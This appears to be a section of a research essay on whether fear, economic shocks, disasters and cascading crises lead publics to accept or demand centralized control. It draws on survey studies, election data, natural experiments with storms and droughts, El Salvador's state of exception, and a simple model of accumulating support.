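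Later research on COVID-19 partly contradicts Davis and Silver. In an experiment in *I trust you, but I'm scared!* (2024), trust raised support for restrictive measures, but only among participants who were not anxious. *Authoritarian Backsliding?* describes a similar pattern in Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom, where worry about the virus weakened the link between trust and support for restrictions.

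In 2001, fear produced consent mainly in people who trusted the government, but in the epidemic, frightened people seem to have consented whether they trusted it or not. This is probably because the measures were different. People who distrust the police see a wiretap as a threat, whereas a curfew is meant to protect them from a virus that is dangerous whether or not they trust the government. AI surveillance is more like a wiretap, so trust should matter more for public consent to it.

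Distrust doesn't always protect liberty, though. Zagré (2025), in *Terrorism & Democracy in Burkina-Faso*, compared districts where terrorist attacks succeeded with districts where they failed. Successful attacks lowered trust in the presidency and parliament and increased support for military rule. Distrust of elected politicians may lead citizens who still trust the army to hand it power.

### How quickly consent fades

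Gallup asked the same question many times, so its polls are a good record of how long the mood after September 11 lasted. In January 2002, 47 percent of Americans said the government should take all necessary steps against terrorism even if these violated civil liberties. That share fell to 33 percent within eight months, by September 2002, and was 30 percent in June 2015.

During COVID-19, people's willingness to sacrifice rights began to decline within weeks. It fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between late March and mid-June 2020, as infections and worry about health also fell. But the relationship between worry and willingness stayed about as strong through the following winter. People apparently became less willing because they were less afraid, not because they had changed their minds about the trade-off, so they could become willing again in the next wave.

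Trust declined more steadily. *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that across 36 rounds of interviews in Germany between April 2020 and April 2022, the share of people who found government information credible fell overall, as did the share who thought the measures adequate. The decline in perceived adequacy is harder to interpret, because someone who stops calling the rules adequate may want them looser or stricter.

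Public support for restrictive policies doesn't always rise immediately after a crisis. In *Wait and see?*, a study of opinion after terrorist attacks, support rose later, and only among people without a college degree, by about 40 percent of a standard deviation. The delay suggests that politicians or the media contributed to the increase, since panic should have shown up in the first days.

In Burkina Faso, a successful attack raised support for military rule by only one percentage point and lowered support for democracy by 0.91 points. The effect appeared a year after the attack and faded after about three years. Nationally, support for military rule rose from 42 percent in 2012 to 70 percent in 2022, far more than these local effects can explain. The local estimates leave out any fear that spread across the whole country, so the true effect of terrorism could be larger. Even if consent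 fades after three years, that is long enough for a government to entrench new powers. American opinion turned within a year of the September 11 attacks, but Congress did not replace the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after them, until 2015.

### From "would accept" to "demands"

Whether a majority supports surveillance often depends on how the question is worded. After September 11, a survey by National Public Radio, Harvard's Kennedy School and the health research organization KFF found that the vast majority of Americans would give up "some" civil liberties to fight terrorism. But in 2001 only 35 percent supported letting the government read emails and tap phones without a court order, as Davis reports in The Conversation (2015). In 2006, when a poll asked about monitoring "suspected terrorists", 54 percent thought it was right. Most people assume that phrase doesn't include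 them, and the wording doesn't mention how the government decides who is a suspect.

The COVID-19 questions were also slanted, because each statement gave a reason for the restriction, such as quick and accurate decisions, and no reason against it. Fewer people would probably have agreed if the interviewer had added that officials might keep the data for ten years. The experiment with the warning about China and South Korea suggests the same.

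Respondents seem to have answered the questions about lives saved loosely, even though these questions look more precise. On average, they wanted a policy to prevent 43 of every 100 deaths before they would support a recommendation to stay at home, and 52 before they would support arresting people who went out without permission. Few people can think that advice needs almost as strong a justification as arrest. The ranking of the policies is believable, but the exact thresholds mean little.

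People asked to choose between safety and civil liberties recognize what they could lose either way. In *Trading-off health safety, civil liberties, and unemployment based on communication strategies*, participants considered voting to keep or lift COVID-19 measures. They rated the danger of lifting the measures at 5.44 on a seven-point scale, and the loss of freedom from keeping them even higher.

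Almost all of the consent in the COVID-19 surveys covered only the crisis itself, because the statements specified "during a crisis like the current one". People who agreed to share location data under those terms had not agreed to share it afterwards. Politicians may interpret such consent more broadly. In October 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney said that the new security measures would become "a permanent part of the way we live", but public support for putting security ahead of liberty later fell.

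Going along with a measure is even weaker evidence of public demand than agreeing to it in a survey. The Loop's *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic* notes that the public broadly accepted lockdowns, curfews and phone surveillance, but usually after governments had imposed them. *A Climate of Threat and Vulnerability*, the opening chapter of Davis's book on the period after September 11, warns against reading silence as agreement. People who thought their views were unpopular kept quiet, and few politicians wanted to look unpatriotic. Many of the new police powers came through executive orders, or through rule changes that officials announced quietly in the government's official journal, so much of the public never had a clear chance to object, let alone ask for them.

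## Disasters, economic shocks and the turn to strong leaders

Link 3 holds only if voters act on their changed attitudes and the leaders they choose weaken parliament, the courts or elections. Researchers have looked for this after bank crashes, storms and droughts, and found that some shocks hurt democracy while others led to it.

### Elections after financial crises

The longest record of how voters react to economic shocks is *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), which covers the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. It examines the years after systemic banking crises, in which bank runs and heavy losses lead to bankruptcies, forced mergers or government rescues. Its figures for extremist parties start in 1919 because earlier sources are too poor to classify parties.

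Far-right parties averaged about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. After adjusting for growth and inflation, the researchers estimate that a crisis raises the far-right vote by about 30 percent, so a party with 10 percent of the vote would reach 13. Far-left parties made no comparable gains. Since the Second World War, most of the increase has gone to populist parties such as the Dutch Party for Freedom, with less going to openly fascist ones.

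To check whether any bad recession has the same effect, the researchers compared financial crises with ordinary recessions and with deep slumps that involved no banking crash. The table shows the estimated rise in the far-right vote after five years, in log points, which are roughly percentage changes.

| Type of downturn | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a financial crisis | 33 | 38 | 36 |
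| Ordinary recession | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Deep slump without a financial crisis | 12 | 26 | 29 |

Since 1950, financial crises have clearly had a larger effect on support for the far right than ordinary recessions. It is less certain whether they have had a larger effect than deep slumps. The postwar estimate for deep slumps, 29, is so imprecise that their true effect could be zero or larger than that of a financial crisis. Between the wars, the far right gained after every type of downturn.

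The gains also fade. They peak around the fifth year and are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth, though eight years is long enough for two elections in most countries.

A far-right vote is an imperfect sign of demand for centralized control. Italy's Northern League, for example, rose from 1.3 percent of the vote in 1987 to 8.7 percent in 1992, after a banking crisis, but it was a federalist party that wanted to take power away from Rome.

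Financial crises also made governments weaker. In elections after postwar crises, governing parties lost about 4.4 percentage points, and on average one more party entered parliament. Across all crises since 1919, strikes, riots and demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year to almost 3. A government with a smaller majority and more unrest is badly placed to gather power, though years of deadlock could make a strong leader more attractive later.

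After deep slumps without a banking crash, voters instead rallied behind the government, whose vote share was about 9 percent higher by the third year and back to normal by the fifth. Funke and colleagues suggest that people excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock but blame a banking crash on favoritism and bad policy. They also mention unpopular bank bailouts and bitter disputes between debtors and creditors as possible causes, but they did not test these explanations.

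### The failure of Danatbank

Germany's 1931 banking crisis is a better test of whether blame matters. Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, collapsed that July after a large textile firm defaulted on its loans. Newspapers singled out Danatbank and its manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda presented the crisis as proof that Jews controlled finance.

*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, measures the effect of Danatbank's failure by comparing German towns that had depended on the bank with towns that had not. Incomes fell by 7.8 percentage points more in the dependent towns. The Nazi vote there grew by up to 2.9 points more between September 1930 and July 1932, when the average gain was about 17 points. The two groups of towns had voted alike in every earlier national election, so the dependent towns were probably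 not already more inclined to the Nazis.

The effect was about twice as large, at 6 points, in towns with a history of anti-Semitism, such as those that had persecuted Jews in the Middle Ages or voted for anti-Jewish parties before 1914. Another big bank, Dresdner Bank, failed in the same crisis and did similar economic damage, but the public blamed it less, and its failure brought no comparable surge in Nazi votes. Hardship alone therefore can't explain the effect, since hardship helped the Nazis most where people already had someone to blame.

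Even so, the failure of Danatbank explains only a modest part of the Nazi rise, since towns that had no dealings with the bank also saw most of the 17-point gain.

### Storms on islands

Politics can cause a banking crisis, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Politics does not cause storms, so *Storm Autocracies* (2022), by Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, uses storms in island countries as a natural experiment, in which nature assigns the treatment roughly at random. Geography determines whether an island lies in the path of storms or, like Iceland, outside it, and even on a storm-prone island no government can know which year will be bad. A storm can also cross most of a small island, whereas a hurricane in Louisiana leaves most of the United States untouched.

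The researchers followed island countries from 1950 to 2020, leaving out tiny ones and very large ones such as Australia. They measured democracy with the Polity score, a standard index from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They controlled for permanent differences between countries, each country's long-term trend, and events that affected all countries in the same year.

In the year after a major storm, a country's score was about 0.7 points lower, or 3.5 percent of the 20-point scale. A second storm measure, based on wind speed, air pressure and the length of the storm's path over land, put the drop at 4.25 percent. The researchers found no such effect in coastal or landlocked countries.

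They also report a fall of 5.4 points, about a quarter of the scale, over six to seven years. That figure adds up the separate effects of each year's storms, so it applies to a country that has a bad storm year every year. Dividing it by seven suggests that a single bad year leaves the score about 0.8 points lower for each of the next seven years, which would be a lasting loss but not one that many people would call a change of regime.

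Rahman and colleagues explain this as a bargain, which they model as a two-step game. The government first decides whether to provide relief and whether to rule more harshly, and citizens then decide whether to rebel. Without relief, homeless and hungry people have good reason to revolt, and a revolt harms a democratic government more than an autocratic one, which keeps its army ready. With relief, people have too much to lose by rebelling, so the government can also rule more harshly. Because the government can foresee these responses, the game has only one stable outcome, in which it provides relief and becomes more autocratic, and citizens put up with it. Their main example is Rafael Trujillo, who silenced the opposition in the Dominican Republic in the years after a hurricane in 1930.

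Some of the data are consistent with the bargain. Political rights ratings worsened after major storms, but storms did not make coups more likely or bring elections forward. Foreign disaster aid rose in storm years and was associated with weaker political rights, while ordinary development aid was associated with stronger ones. According to Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations*, donors often tie ordinary aid to democratic commitments but attach no such conditions to disaster aid.

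The study uses ratings of governments, not islanders' opinions, so it can't show that anyone accepted the bargain. The ratings would look the same if governments had taken advantage of people too busy rebuilding their homes to protest. Even if islanders did accept the bargain, they were tolerating a strong leader rather than calling for one.

### Shocks that opened the way to democracy

Droughts in Africa had the opposite effect. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) compared rainfall, income and democracy scores in sub-Saharan countries from 1980 to 2004. It estimates that a temporary 1 percent fall in income raised a country's democracy score by 0.9 percentage points. The same fall raised the yearly chance that an autocracy would become a democracy by 1.3 points, more than a third of the usual 3.6 percent. Madagascar held free elections after a severe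 drought in 1990, and droughts also preceded free elections in Mali in 1992 and a multiparty constitution in Mozambique.

A theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson suggests how a drought can lead to elections. A farmer who marches on the capital leaves his fields and may be shot. In a drought the fields are worth little, so he gives up less by marching. The ruler could offer cheap grain, but the protesters know he may withdraw it once the rain returns and they go home. They therefore hold out for something harder to take back, such as elections. The ruler agrees if he would lose less by doing so than by repressing the protests.

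If the explanation is right, rain should matter only where it affects income. Consistent with this, Brückner and Ciccone found that rainfall had no significant effect on income or democracy where farming was a small part of the economy. But the result depends on how they measure drought. When they used the year-to-year change in rainfall instead of its level, the effect was positive, negative or absent, depending on the measure of democracy. They argue that the level is the right choice because, in the theory, people compare this year with what they expect in future.

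The pattern extends beyond Africa. In *Do output contractions trigger democratic change*, Burke and Leigh (2010) studied 154 countries from 1963 to 2007, using weather and commodity prices to isolate changes in growth that politics had not caused. Faster growth made a move toward democracy less likely in the short run. According to *Growth is good for dictators* (El Amrani, 2010), Burke and Leigh estimate that a one-year recession that cuts growth by 6 percentage points raises an autocracy's chance of major democratic reform the next year by 8 points.

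Such gains can last. Ciccone and Ismailov's *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization* covers the 20% of countries that depend most on farming. Very dry and very wet years damaged harvests and made democratization more likely, and the new democracies outlasted the bad harvests that had led to them. By contrast, eight years after a banking crash, most of the far right's gains in rich countries had become too small to measure reliably.

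Earthquakes seem to push countries both toward and away from democracy. *The Shocking Origins of Political Transitions* (2017), by the storm researchers and a colleague, found both effects in 160 countries between 1950 and 2007. They attributed the push toward democracy to citizens' anger at the government in office.

### Voters who punish, and democracies that last

In a democracy, citizens can act on that anger by voting against the government in an ordinary election. The storm researchers review several studies in which voters did so. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters punished leaders for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. A study led by Shawn Cole found that voters punished the ruling party for bad weather, but that fewer did so when the government responded vigorously.

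Voters' habit of punishing the government can remove a strongman as easily as a moderate. It can also put a strongman in office, because voters who want the government out may choose whichever party attacks it most fiercely, as many Germans did in 1932. Punishing the government is therefore not evidence that voters want a strong leader, even when they elect one.

Many democracies survived the Great Depression, which is usually cited as a warning. Among the major industrial countries, only the United States had a slump as severe as Germany's, and it kept its elections, courts and Congress. New parties entered parliament in Australia and Canada. Far-right parties gained votes in Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, as Funke and colleagues note, but took power in none of them. In a list of democratic breakdowns since the 1800s, Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, attributes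 those in Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway to invasion, which came several years after the worst of the slump.

The democracy's age may have made a difference. Treisman cites research by the political scientist Milan Svolik that a democracy's odds of survival improve sharply after about 20 years. Germany's was about 14 years old when Hitler became chancellor. Treisman himself found that democracies were less likely to fail if they were rich, had lasted a long time or were growing quickly. In one version of his analysis, each extra percentage point of growth was associated with about an 8 percent lower risk of breakdown. By that estimate, a recession that cut growth by 6 points would raise the risk by about 65 percent.

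IGCC, the University of California's institute on global conflict, reports a similar figure for natural disasters, which it says make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly because of emergency measures. Such multipliers matter most where the risk is already high. If a young, poor democracy has a 4 percent chance of failing in a given year, multiplying that by 1.65 raises it to 6.6 percent. The same multiplier would raise an old, rich democracy's chance from 0.1 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

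Treisman also questions whether changes in public attitudes lead to changes in regimes. He reanalyzed a large study of public support for democracy and found that falling support was followed by democratic decline in "electoral" democracies, which hold real elections but have weaker courts and rights. He found no such link in "liberal" democracies, where courts and rights are stronger. A frightened public that loses faith in democracy may therefore be a much greater danger in Thailand than in Sweden. Leaders can also damage a democracy that citizens still want, as in Poland, Hungary and the United States, where the quality of democracy fell while public support for it was generally rising.

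### What separates the outcomes

Differences in starting regime explain part of the contradiction between the drought and storm studies. The estimate of transitions to democracy after droughts includes only countries that were not yet democracies, so it cannot show droughts ending a democracy. The island countries averaged about 4.7 on the Polity scale, so their scores could fall a long way. A shock may unsettle whatever system is in place, which would help democracy in dictatorships and hurt it in young democracies even if people's views of strong leaders stayed the same.

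Who gains from a crisis seems to depend on whom people blame. If they blame the government, it loses votes or, in a dictatorship, has to make concessions. If they blame a minority, foreigners or criminals, they may turn to whoever promises to punish that group. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which anger at terrorists changed opinion and other threats did not. It also suggests that leaders have a strong incentive to find a culprit quickly, because without one, people may hold them responsible for a disaster such as a drought.

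Citizens rightly want competent disaster relief, but it protects would-be autocrats as well as other leaders. A government that rescues people quickly keeps its voters, and on the islands it may also have gained room to restrict their rights. A bungled rescue can bring a government down. Drought may protect autocrats less than storms do, because a failed harvest leaves a farming state short of money, while a hurricane brings foreign aid within weeks. That is a guess from comparing studies of different regions and periods, and a fair test would compare both kinds of disaster in the same countries.

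### El Salvador's state of exception

El Salvador is the clearest modern case of popular emergency rule. After gangs killed 87 people over one weekend in March 2022, President Nayib Bukele asked the Legislative Assembly, which his party controlled, for a state of exception, the country's term for a state of emergency. The Assembly suspended several rights, including the rights of people under arrest to be told why and to have a lawyer from the start. It also let the police hold people for 15 days before bringing them to a judge, up from three. The law limits each declaration to 30 days, but the Assembly had renewed the state of exception more than 40 times by the end of 2025.

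By mid-2025, police in El Salvador had arrested more than 85,000 people, over 1 percent of the population. President Nayib Bukele acknowledged in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people, and human rights groups have documented torture and several hundred deaths in custody.

Most Salvadorans appear to have approved. Polls have regularly put support for Bukele at 80 percent or more, and in February 2024 he won re-election with about 85 percent of the vote, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid consecutive terms. In July 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits.

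El Salvador had all the conditions for a turn to a strong leader. Its democracy was only about 30 years old and already weakened, since Bukele's party had replaced the attorney general and the top constitutional judges in 2021. People had an obvious culprit in the gangs, which had extorted money from shopkeepers and bus drivers for years. Life also became visibly safer. The official count of murders fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024, and people could visit relatives in neighborhoods that a rival gang had once closed to them.

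Those numbers make the policy look somewhat more effective than it was. The official count leaves out people killed in clashes with the police, and murders had already fallen by more than 80 percent between 2015 and 2021. Journalists and the United States government have said that Bukele's officials made secret deals with the gangs before 2022. According to the news site El Faro, the killings in March 2022 followed the breakdown of such a deal. If so, the government helped cause the crisis that it used to justify the emergency, and most voters did not hold it responsible.

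The order of events matters for link 3, because Bukele was about as popular before the emergency as after it and had already taken control of the courts. The March killings therefore gave a popular leader a reason to use powers he could already obtain, rather than creating the demand for a strong leader, and voters rewarded him when the streets became safer. Years of gang violence may well have made him popular, but that was a long hardship rather than a sudden shock.

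Polls probably overstate Bukele's support. The police have made arrests on anonymous tips, so people have good reason to tell pollsters they approve of him. But fear is unlikely to explain most of his support, because his ratings were just as high before the mass arrests began, and he won a similar share of the vote in 2024. That election wasn't fair, since he controlled the courts and faced a weak and divided opposition, but people could vote against him in secret.

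Neither the polls nor the election can show how many Salvadorans would still want the state of emergency if they felt safe without it. A mother who approves because her son can now walk to school may want the soldiers to stay, or may only fear that the gangs will come back when the soldiers leave. Pollsters would record her as a supporter either way. Each year without gangs also gives the government another reason to call the emergency a success and renew it.

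## What changes when one crisis leads to another

El Salvador's gang violence was a single long crisis. Link 4 is the claim that cascading crises push the public further toward centralized control than separate crises would. Few studies have tested this directly. Researchers know a fair amount about how crises spread and how people react to one long crisis, but hardly anyone has followed the same people through several linked ones.

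### How crises become linked

Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s for problems that reinforce one another. Researchers at the Cascade Institute in Canada have since developed it into a theory of how crises in different systems, such as energy, food, health and finance, become entangled.

In the theory, a crisis needs both a slow stress and a fast trigger. A stress builds up over years and makes a system more fragile, and a trigger is the sudden event that pushes the weakened system into crisis. Before 2008, banks spent years trading obscure securities whose value depended on overpriced houses, and they held so many of the same securities that one bank's losses threatened the rest. The collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger, though in a sounder banking system it might have been an ordinary bankruptcy.

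Crises can spread between systems in several ways. One event can hit two systems at once, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed disrupted both energy and food supplies. Stress in one system can also trigger a crisis in another. A warming climate, for example, drives wild animals into new areas, where they may pass a virus to people. And a crisis can weaken a connected system, as when heavy government spending to support people during COVID-19 helped cause later inflation.

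The most dangerous pattern is a loop. Suppose inflation brings to power a populist who cuts trade ties with other countries. The economy gets worse, the leader blames foreigners, and angry voters give the leader still more power. Polycrisis researchers see this loop in Venezuela and Turkey, among other countries. But it works only if voters also blame foreigners, and after droughts and bank crashes they have often blamed whoever was in office.

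Some critics call polycrisis a buzzword, since crises also overlapped in the 1970s, when oil shocks contributed to inflation and slow growth. The bigger limitation for link 4 is that the theory explains how failures spread between systems far better than it explains what frightened people then want from their government.

### A payment failure, day by day

In a hypothetical country, most people carry little cash, supermarkets hold about three days' food, and two companies process nearly all card payments. These conditions are stresses, but nobody complains about them because they also make shopping quick and cheap. One Monday, hackers shut down both companies.

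On Monday card terminals stop working, and the cash machines are empty by evening. On Tuesday filling stations can't take card payments, so some delivery drivers stay at home. On Wednesday supermarkets miss their deliveries, and customers who still have cash buy twice what they need, which empties the shelves faster than the missed deliveries alone would have. On Thursday a crowd breaks into a supermarket. On Friday the government declares a state of emergency and a night curfew. The curfew keeps warehouse workers off the night shift, so on Saturday there is even less food.

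People's demands change during the week. On Monday they want their cards to work. By Thursday shopkeepers want soldiers at the door, and by Saturday some residents may want the government to ration food and use software to check every buyer's identity. The shortage and looting create much more of the demand for control than the hack, which by itself would have frightened few people. This is the best reason to expect a cascade to increase that demand more than its first event would alone.

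The demand for centralized control may be avoidable. If the card terminals could store payments for a few days and settle them later, the cascade would stop on Monday afternoon, and nobody would be asking for soldiers. Polycrisis researchers recommend buffers of this kind, which don't require giving the executive new power.

### What the warnings of late 2026 show

Attacks like the one on Monday are becoming easier to attempt. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI tools since at least October against governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026). A human sets the goal, and the software plans the steps, runs the hacking tools and moves on to the next target. The same week, CISA, the US agency for cyber defense, said it had responded to "numerous"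 incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

The FBI named no victims and gave no count, and CISA did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. CISA also stressed that the tools speed up familiar techniques and do not add new ones. The security firm CrowdStrike gave better numbers for one October campaign, in which a group based in China targeted more than 200 organizations and planted malware at nine.

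Within three weeks, British officials went from warning of a possible rise in cyberattacks to reporting one. On November 3, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had by then seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws, but not a matching rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On November 24, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used only old weaknesses. Some of the attacks caused downtime (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The agency also forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

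These warnings are good evidence that attacks have become more frequent, faster and cheaper. None describes an attack that stopped a country's payments or emptied its shops, and none measures how the public reacted.

Unrelated crises may still raise perceived threat. In the weeks before the FBI's announcement, outages hit Microsoft services and several federal agencies. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. Someone who loses email one week and reads about AI hackers the next can easily connect the two. People may therefore react to a cascade that never happened, just as they may overlook a real one.

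### Do fears add up?

Repeated shocks could affect public demand for centralized control in at least three ways. The first is accumulation, in which each shock arrives before the fear from the last one has faded, so support for strong measures rises. The second is fatigue, in which people grow tired of restrictions or used to danger, so each shock affects them less. The third is blame, in which people decide that the government can't protect them and lose trust in it. The three can operate together. The effect of blame on demand is the hardest to predict, because a person who has lost trust may oppose giving the current government more power but still vote for an outsider who promises to seize it.

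Worry can accumulate across crises only if people can worry about several things at once, and two studies suggest they can. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023) used the sudden arrival of COVID-19 to test the hypothesis that a new worry pushes out an old one. As people paid more attention to the virus, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry less about climate change. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compares surveys of 27 European Union countries from January 2022, just before the invasion, and from that autumn. Fear of climate change had risen in 19 of them, though Europe's very hot, dry summer in between probably contributed.

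People can worry about two crises without wanting the government to act on both. King's College London's *Short-term priorities can 'crowd out' support for climate policies* (2024) describes research in which more immediate crises drew public support away from climate policy. Fears may therefore accumulate while demand for government action shifts to the newest crisis. In the invented country, for example, hardly anyone is campaigning for better cybersecurity on Saturday.

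Unlike isolated shocks, cascades could also make society itself seem to be falling apart, a perception psychologists call anomie. PsyPost's *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders* reports survey data in which people who saw more anomie felt more powerless and more uncertain about politics, and those feelings were associated with stronger authoritarian values. This indirect link between anomie and authoritarian values was small, and the researchers tested its steps separately in three experiments with 846 Americans.

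Imagined threats can also change which kind of government people prefer. In three studies with 1,021 participants, *Democratic and Authoritarian Government Preferences in Times of Crisis* found that participants who imagined a threat rated representative government lower and rated less democratic alternatives relatively higher. Threats from abroad had a larger effect than threats from within the country. Participants under threat also cared less about whether decisions came from a fair process.

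None of this shows that a second threat shifts people's views further than the first did. Polls do show that many people now feel threatened by several problems at once. In GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge* (2026), people in 33 markets ranked war, climate change and extreme poverty as the most urgent problems, while the war in Iran was raising energy costs for households already struggling with prices. But people who consider a problem urgent would not necessarily give up a parliament to solve it.

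### Do people tire?

Fatigue has the most research, nearly all of it about COVID-19. Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, define pandemic fatigue as a gradual weariness with protective behavior, including the effort of keeping up with the news. They note that researchers have disputed whether it exists.

The dispute is partly about what people got tired of. *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 49,116 people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. Fatigue grew with time and the strictness of the rules, but fell when deaths rose. People were evidently tired of the restrictions rather than numb to the danger, and a deadlier wave made the restrictions easier to bear.

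The strongest evidence against a general decline in support comes from the Netherlands. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* (de Wit, de Ridder and colleagues, 2023) followed 54,010 people through 12 rounds of questions between April 2020 and May 2021. Average support for every measure stayed above the middle of a five-point scale, and there was no gradual decline across all of them. Support was highest for hygiene, quarantine and face masks, and lowest for limits on visitors and foreign travel. Support for the rules that restricted social life most fell fastest among younger and highly educated people. The participants, 57 percent of whom were highly educated, were volunteers, so people who had lost patience with the subject may have been missing.

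In studies that De Wit and colleagues review, public cooperation with pandemic measures seems to decline early and then stabilize. In the United States, support for social distancing dropped from 89 percent in April 2020 to 79 percent in July and was still 78 percent in November. Across 14 countries, mask wearing increased over time, while avoidance of gatherings fell and then partly recovered. In a German experiment, acceptance of a lockdown depended mostly on how long it would last and much less on how extensive it was.

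Public support for a measure seems to depend heavily on how much it disrupts daily life, which complicates link 4. People tire of lockdowns because they have to change their behavior every day, but a camera that identifies passers-by requires no effort from them. Fatigue may therefore reduce support for curfews while leaving support for surveillance almost unchanged, though nobody seems to have tested this over several crises.

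Getting used to danger is a separate process, and there is less evidence for it. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a study of China's zero-COVID policy, describes people becoming desensitized to news and statistics about the virus. After the second London Bridge attack, the rise in support for tougher security policies was about 30 percent smaller than after the first, but the comparison is rough because the second attack also killed fewer people, two compared with eight.

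### Do people blame the government?

The best evidence for blame comes from a panel survey of people in Denmark, Hungary, Italy and the United States, who were questioned up to three times in 2020. In *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen (2023) combined four measures of support for the political system and compared the results with surveys from 2017 and 2018. Support was 0.26 standard deviations below the 2017–2018 level in April, 0.32 below in the summer and 0.37 below in December. If support follows a bell curve, the average person in December was about as supportive as someone at the 36th percentile in the earlier surveys. Some of the April gap may predate the pandemic, but the later decline happened during it.

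Three of the four measures fell: satisfaction with the system, pride in being a citizen, and the belief that the country was democratically governed. The fourth, which combined support for democracy with rejection of army rule and of a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, did not fall. On average, then, people became less happy with how their democracy was working but no more in favor of replacing it.

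Changes within individuals were less reassuring. When people felt more burdened by the epidemic than before, their support fell by 2.5 to 5 percentage points on each of the four measures, including the one about strong leaders. Comparing people with themselves rules out fixed differences between them, but it doesn't show which change came first. Bor and colleagues found signs that the influence also ran the other way, since people who lost faith in the system reported a heavier burden in the next round. Attitudes toward surveillance barely changed. People whose sense of anomie grew became slightly less opposed to it, while a heavier burden made no clear difference.

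People felt less burdened in the summer of 2020 and more burdened again in winter, but their support for the system kept falling throughout. If trust takes longer to recover than fear takes to fade, people will enter a second crisis less frightened than at the height of the first but also less trusting than before it.

Europe's experience since then has been mixed. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, argues in *Trust in crisis* (2024) that years of crises have eroded trust in institutions. It lists COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, energy and food prices, and the cost of living. The last three form a real cascade, in which each led to the next. However, Kersting, Schütte and colleagues (2026) compared the same voters in ten countries in 2018 and 2023 and found that some had returned from populist to mainstream parties and become less Eurosceptic. This may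 be a rally effect, in which case it may fade.

People who blame their government do not always turn away from democracy, and those who protest for ministers to resign are using a check on the executive. Eurofound found that voting and protest rose during the financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the epidemic, especially where people disliked the government's response.

How people respond to a crisis may depend on how much they trusted their government beforehand. The political scientist Theodoros Ntounias thinks climate disasters will strengthen support for protective policies where Europeans trust their governments. Where they don't, he warns of a cycle in which disasters help elect anti-system parties that weaken the state, so the next disaster does more damage and further reduces trust.

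### An invented model

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the spacing of shocks. Suppose each shock adds 10 points to support for emergency powers, and the added support halves every 12 months. With a gap of *g* months between shocks, the peaks settle at

10 / (1 − 2^(−g/12))

When equally severe shocks arrive every 24 months, a quarter of the earlier support remains at the next shock, and the peaks settle near 13 points. When they arrive every 6 months, about 71 percent remains, and the peaks settle near 34 points.

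With fatigue added, each new shock has 30 percent less effect than the one before. The table also includes a blame version, in which every shock still adds 10 points, but each one after the first permanently lowers support by 4 points.

| Shock | Accumulation, every 24 months | Accumulation, every 6 months | Fatigue, every 6 months | Blame, every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
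| 2 | 12.5 | 17.1 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 22.1 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 25.6 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 12.3 | 12.1 |

With fatigue or blame, support rises and then falls, and the two columns never differ by more than about a point. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so polls on emergency powers alone could not show whether the public was tired or disillusioned. The difference would become clear after two quiet years following the fifth shock, when support would still be about 3 points above its starting level in the fatigue version but 9 points below it in the blame version.

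The model does not account for one crisis causing another, so an unrelated flood six months after a cyberattack has the same effect as a food shortage that the cyberattack caused. A cascade matters in the model only because it brings shocks closer together. Link 4 needs an additional effect, such as an extra jump when people see that one failure led to another. The model also omits what governments do between shocks, such as keeping surveillance tools in place for the next crisis.

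### What researchers would have to measure

The half-life matters most, and 12 months may be too long. If the 2015 figure in Gallup's polls on terrorism and civil liberties is the normal level, the extra support that followed September 11 halved about every three months. At that rate, extra support would settle near 13 points even with a shock every 6 months, and it would accumulate little unless crises followed each other very quickly.

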